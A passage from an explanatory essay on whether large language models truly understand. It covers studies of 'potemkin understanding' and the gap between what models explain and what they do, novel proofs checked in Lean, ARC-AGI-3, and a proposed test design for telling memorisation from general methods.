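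Even after defining a concept correctly, the models got 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They misjudged about 27.5% of examples, which is reported as a 55% failure rate on a scale where 100% means guessing. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to make the right lines of a poem rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this failure to apply a correctly defined concept "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

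They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Let an interpretation *f* of a concept give 1 to every correct use of it and 0 to everything else, as the person sees it, and let *f*\* be the right interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" set if, for every interpretation *f* that people actually have,

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*.

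Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and write haikus that are wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers all of those questions correctly but still misinterprets the concept. It can then pass an exam that no person could pass without understanding the subject.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition isn't reliable evidence of understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter test that also required models to judge several examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on further examples. But the test had no human comparison group, so we can't tell how much worse than people the models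 were. The post's author doubts that people would fail as often.

The models also contradicted themselves. When GPT-4o judged examples it had written, its verdict didn't match what it had set out to write in about 32% of cases. For o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, the figure was about 1.5%. But on a harder test, in which models wrote new questions, answered them and graded the answers, o3-mini gave the wrong grade about a third of the time, slightly more often than the average model.

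Models of 2026 still show a gap between what they say and what they do, though it can be much smaller. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested them on decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the model mentioned the right next step in its reasoning but didn't follow it in its final decision. The gap was largest in cautious models, which listed the right treatment among several acceptable ones and then asked for more information. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one. A model that lists the right treatment among others may not know that it is the right one, so these percentages could overstate how often models failed to act on what they knew.

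A model may also describe the right algorithm and then fail to follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "knowing-doing gap" and points out that developers can avoid it by having another program run the algorithm the model writes. Similarly, a person who can explain long division may lose track halfway through a long problem and use a calculator.

In a March 2026 study, Chacón Sartori measured explanation and action separately, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5. The model first tuned a compiler, which turns a program into instructions a processor can carry out. Its changes helped 72% of the time, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. In one case, its explanation was that the changes would reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the failure rate stayed at about 22.2%.

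The model then tuned the training of a small image network, where the causes of problems were more directly visible. This time 90% of its explanations matched, but only 60% of its changes helped. It once correctly diagnosed why training had become unstable and tried a standard remedy, but the error then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

The first result is a serious problem for anyone who treats a good explanation as evidence of understanding, because the model's explanations were equally coherent whether they were right or wrong. The second is less damaging than it sounds, because a doctor can diagnose a disease without being able to cure it. Chacón Sartori proposes that a system understands only if its actions succeed because its explanation is correct. He accepts that experiments in two subjects can't establish how often correct explanations and successful actions occur without each other.

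### Games without instructions

Researchers can make a question unfamiliar by inventing the rules behind it. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) does this with tasks that resemble made-up languages. Every model showed some sign of following every rule except the hardest, which only some followed. A model can't have memorised the answers if the rules didn't exist when it was trained, though it may have been trained on many languages with similar rules.

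ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts the player into small, game-like environments without explaining the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. Leading models have since done far better.

A low score on this test describes only the models that took it, so it doesn't establish a limit on what this kind of training can produce. In March a sceptic could have cited the test as something that people understood and trained networks didn't.

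How much credit a model deserves for a high score depends partly on the setup, the software that connects it to the games. A setup can determine how a game appears to the model and how much of its earlier play the model can consult. This help is like giving a person pen and paper. But if the setup also told the model how to explore, the engineers would deserve some of the credit.

Sceptics can also say that a test like this becomes more familiar with time, because developers who know its format can train their models on similar games. A later model may therefore face new games of a kind it has practised, which makes the test weaker than it was for the first models. Passing still requires much more than recalling an answer, because practice on one game doesn't reveal the rules of another.

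### Proofs that nobody had written

By autumn 2026, AI models had proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, and computers had checked many of the proofs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

If nobody had written down a proof, the model can't have retrieved it whole from its training data. Block's lookup machine could have produced such a proof only if one of its programmers had already proved the theorem.

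A proof can be new even if most of its ideas are old, and mathematicians build on earlier work too. Having those ideas in the training data doesn't explain how the model combined them to solve a problem that nobody had solved.

These results are strong evidence of understanding as an ability, at least in mathematics, but much weaker evidence of understanding in the other two senses. We can't tell from a proof which circuits produced it, and Searle's followers can accept every proof as correct and still say that the symbols mean nothing to the model.

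### Whether search with a checker is elimination again

Defenders of the elimination argument can reply that a system could generate a great many attempts and use a checker to reject the wrong ones until a right one was left. The checker would do the same job as the operator who throws away beads. This reply is better than claiming that the proofs were stored.

The strength of this reply depends on how the model produces its attempts. Suppose a proof has 200 steps of ten tokens each, and the checker rejects a wrong step as soon as the model proposes it. If the model chose tokens at random, the first step alone would take about 10⁴⁷ attempts, like any other ten-token answer. If one in ten of its proposals were right, it would need about ten attempts for each step and 2,000 for the whole proof. The checker works the same way in both cases and does nothing to improve the proposals, so the model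 succeeds in the second case because its proposals are good.

Real checkers give less help than this. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it brings the proof closer to completion, and a model could keep adding valid steps such as *x* = *x* forever. So the model also has to propose useful steps, long before a finished proof confirms their usefulness. As in Popper's account, eliminating wrong conjectures doesn't produce new ones. Mathematicians also try ideas and abandon those that fail, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand the theorems they prove.

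Nobody had marked the model's attempts at these theorems, since nobody had a proof. Defenders could say that reinforcement learning had already eliminated the faulty connections by penalising the model's bad proofs on other problems. Even so, training must have left the model with something that works beyond the problems it practised on, which is what their opponents mean by learning something general. Defenders would also need to show that this general ability was present before training and that training only uncovered it. That is hard to believe of a model that first learned its mathematics by predicting text, because every step of that training makes the correct token more likely.

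Their reply is stronger when the answers come mostly from a known method. For example, computers find record prime numbers by testing one candidate after another with a method mathematicians worked out long ago. Few people would say those computers understand prime numbers. When someone has already worked out where to look, testing many candidates can achieve a lot without much new insight.

### A test that could tell the two sides apart

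A better test would use questions that researchers wrote after the model's training ended and kept private. The questions should be new in kind, because changing only the numbers in an old problem tests very little. Researchers should also vary each question, sometimes in ways that change the answer and sometimes in ways that don't. Chen and colleagues mention the philosopher James Woodward's view that seeing how things are connected means being able to answer "what if things had been different?" questions. In the kiwi problem, a researcher could ask what happens if Oliver throws away the five small kiwis. The right answer would then be 185, but a model that had merely learned to ignore odd clauses would answer 190.

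Each question that asks a model to explain a concept should be paired with one that asks it to apply the concept. Suppose a model explains 80 out of 100 concepts correctly and applies 80 correctly. If it uses the same internal model of each concept for both tasks, it should tend to get the same 80 right on both. If the two abilities are unrelated, it should get both right for only about 64 concepts (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) and exactly one right for 32. Obscure concepts are harder both to explain and to apply, which would create some overlap anyway, so researchers should compare concepts of similar difficulty. They could also redefine a haiku in the prompt as having lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and see whether the model's haikus change to match. If they don't, the definition probably isn't guiding the writing.

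The pattern of errors can distinguish between models with the same score:

| What the network has learned | How it does on new cases | Where its errors should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stored answers | No better than guessing | Wherever the training data lacked the case |
| A shortcut | Well, while the clue still goes with the answer | Where the clue and the answer come apart |
| Many rules of thumb | Well in some areas and badly in others | Where no rule applies or several conflict |
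| A general method | Well, even if the cases look unfamiliar | Mainly in long or difficult cases |

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* used this approach to compare how often researchers cite a study with how surprising its result is. A network may mix these kinds of learning, so researchers should test each kind of task separately. They should also give people the same questions, with the same time and tools, because an error most people make isn't a good reason to deny that a model understands. When researchers can trace a circuit, they can predict which questions the network will get wrong before asking them, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did with the brackets.
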